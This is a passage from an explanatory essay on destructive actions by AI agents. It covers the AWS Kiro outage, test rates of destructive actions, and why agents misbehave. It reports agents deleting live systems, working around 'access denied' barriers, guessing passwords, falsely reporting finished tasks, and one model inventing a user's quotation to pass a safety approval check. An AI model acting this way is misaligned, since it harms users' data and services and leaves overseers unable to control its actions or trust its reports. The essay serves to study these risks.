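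People disagree about the cause of a third case, which involved Amazon's AI programming tool Kiro. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, let Kiro make changes to a live system. WIXX, summarising a Financial Times report, says Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and interrupted a service for 13 hours. The service was Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending.

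Amazon blames user error. It says that someone set up the access controls wrongly and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. It also says the event was limited to one service in one of 39 regions, did not affect its computing or AI services, and prompted no customer enquiries. The company now requires a second person to review access to live systems. In a statement carried by longform.social, AWS said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. A senior AWS employee quoted by The Decoder said engineers had let an AI agent fix a problem without intervention at least twice, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon denies that a second event affected AWS.

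Both explanations of the December outage can be true. The permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it chose to. Programmers often delete and rebuild a faulty environment, and this does little harm if nobody is using it. Kiro may have done what it intended without considering that customers would lose the service in the meantime. Neither account suggests that it had any aim beyond its task.

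### What did the agents have to lose?

In all three cases, the model behind the agent could have kept running even if the data or the service had been permanently lost. The incidents therefore test whether an agent foresees harm to its task and its users, but not whether it would be more careful with something it needed itself.

A Financial Times article reposted as *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* mentions a separate AWS outage in October 2025 that lasted 15 hours and took ChatGPT offline. An agent with too many permissions could cut off the computers it runs on while repairing cloud systems.

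Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes a small step in that direction. During unrelated work, Fable 5.1 once issued a command to delete a special file that programs use to discard unwanted output. If run with administrator rights, the command could have disrupted other programs on the machine and Fable 5.1's own later commands. Anthropic classed the behaviour as erratic but fairly harmless.

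Agents that keep their own files and memories have more to lose. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with such agents in a live laboratory system, sometimes trying to make them fail. The agents ran destructive commands and used computing resources without control. In several cases, they reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. An agent that is wrong about what it has just done is poorly equipped to predict the effects of its next action.

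A better test of the dependence argument would be to have an agent repair the machine that stores its own memory, and compare its error rate with its rate on a machine it doesn't need. If the two rates were the same, dependence would not be making the agent more careful.

### How often do agents destroy things in tests?

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against such losses. Its count also can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many jobs agents finished safely.

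Developers' tests do give rates. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's results from a test of destructive actions on live systems, published with Claude Mythos Preview in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, covers tests in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and easily confused files:

| Test | Model | Destructive actions |
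|---|---|---|
| Live systems | Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0% |
| Live systems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% |
| Live systems | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.8% |
| Workplace software | GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.4% |
| Workplace software | GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.4% |
| Workplace software | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% |
| Workplace software | GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% |

The two tests are too different to compare one company's models with the other's. OpenAI deliberately made its tests hard, so its rates are probably much higher than those in ordinary use. But the rates fell a lot within each test. Opus 4.6, the model that deleted PocketOS's database, failed ten times as often as Mythos Preview.

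Low rates can still lead to frequent accidents. If Mythos Preview faced 100 situations like those in the test, and each had a separate 0.8 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one destructive action would be

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

or 55 per cent. The security company Gray Swan makes the same point about its tracker of cheating by AI agents, which TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes. Agents meet such opportunities many times a day, so Gray Swan thinks the rate should be very close to zero. Its tracker measures cheating, however, not destruction.

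If a model causes no damage in n tests, its true rate of damage could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 1,000 tests without damage, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent, or 30 destructive actions in 10,000 similar jobs.

### Why the agents do it

OpenAI thinks that misbehaviour in programming work generally comes from both overeagerness to finish the task and a tendency to treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. In another of its tests, where the model met a barrier such as an "access denied" error, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it 64 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 19 per cent. Both models had received the warning, so better perception alone would not have stopped them.

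Training can encourage this. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some exercises rewarded destructive actions. In a small share of them, the model faced a login screen without a password and could score well by guessing common passwords or creating new access keys. The habit spread to other settings. In a later test with login screens, every Claude model Anthropic tested tried to guess or find login details in every run. About half of the exercises in this part of the training rewarded such tricks or allowed them, and Anthropic removed those exercises from future training. The PocketOS agent also got past a login problem by using a token it had not been given for that purpose, though nobody has shown that its training caused this.

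Some destructive actions are deliberate. In one case that Anthropic reports, Fable 5.1 needed computing power for an experiment and could free some by deleting someone else's job. A safety check required the user's explicit approval, so the model invented a quotation from the user. It foresaw the effect of the deletion and intended it. This is the power argument on a very small scale, with the experiment as the goal and the other job as the resource. Such cases are rare. Anthropic found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored, always to complete some version of the user's request.

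### Would a more capable system make fewer mistakes?

A highly capable system would probably see the damage coming. A more capable agent can predict more of an action's consequences, notice that a database is live, and test a risky change on a copy. It can also limit the damage from its errors by keeping backups out of its own reach. Reading the hosting company's documentation might have been enough to save PocketOS's data.

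The falling rates in the table support this, but they don't separate the effect of capability from that of training. OpenAI also ran its workplace tests with a policy on when the model should stop and ask the user for approval, and the rate of destructive actions fell to 0.0 per cent for all four models. With this simple rule, the weaker models therefore did as well as GPT-6 Astra did without it. An agent that follows such a rule doesn't have to foresee the damage itself, as long as it recognises when to ask and the person who answers can foresee it.

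The improvement has also been uneven. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, a newer model, behaved slightly worse overall than Mythos Preview and sometimes still took "reckless or destructive actions". In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. The PocketOS agent had made much the same error three months earlier.

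A lower error rate may also not be enough, because people give more capable systems bigger jobs. The expected damage is

D = n × e × L

where n is the number of actions, e is the share that go wrong and L is the average loss from each error. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a year, one in 1,000 goes wrong, and each error costs $1,000. The expected damage is $10,000 a year. Now suppose its successor makes errors ten times less often, but manages such large systems that each error costs a hundred times as much. The expected damage is then $100,000 a year, ten times what it was before. Errors would have to become a hundred times rarer just to keep the damage the same.

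Rare errors are also harder to learn from. At one error in 100,000 actions, the successor would make no errors in about nine years out of ten. Its owners would see an almost perfect record and might well give it more permissions, even though their expected loss would be the same as with the first agent.

### Damage that appears late

A deleted database is noticed quickly, but damage to soil, groundwater or the climate can take years to appear, and the industry that causes it may keep growing until then. If the effects take three years to show, an industry growing at 2 per cent a year will be about 6 per cent larger by the time anyone sees them, while one that doubles every year will be eight times as large. Faster growth makes it more dangerous to wait and see what happens, so a system has to rely more on prediction.

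How well the system can predict damage depends on which part of the environment is affected. A capable system could calculate the warming from waste heat long before it happened, because the formula uses only a few well-known quantities. It could also list what its power supply requires. Ecosystems are much harder to predict, if Heylighen is right that extra thinking cannot make up for missing data. The premise that the system knows what it needs is therefore much safer for electricity and temperature than for fisheries or soil.

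Thresholds make prediction harder. Suppose a system has safely reached a pollution level of 50 and knows only that a collapse will begin somewhere between 50 and 100, with every level equally likely. Raising the level to 51 carries a 2 per cent risk. Raising it to 75 carries a 50 per cent risk, whether the system does it in one step or in 25. Small steps help only if the system can see that it has crossed the threshold and can still go back.

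Sometimes the system could get earlier warning by measuring something else. The acidity of a buffered liquid changes little while plenty of buffer remains, then changes quickly once the buffer is nearly used up. Measuring the remaining buffer could therefore reveal the danger much earlier than measuring only the acidity. For a real river or forest, the system would first have to discover what acts as the buffer.

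Option value, the benefit of keeping choices open, gives a careful system a reason to hold back until it knows whether it needs the forest. If it learns that it doesn't, it will have foreseen the damage correctly and will have one less reason to prevent it.
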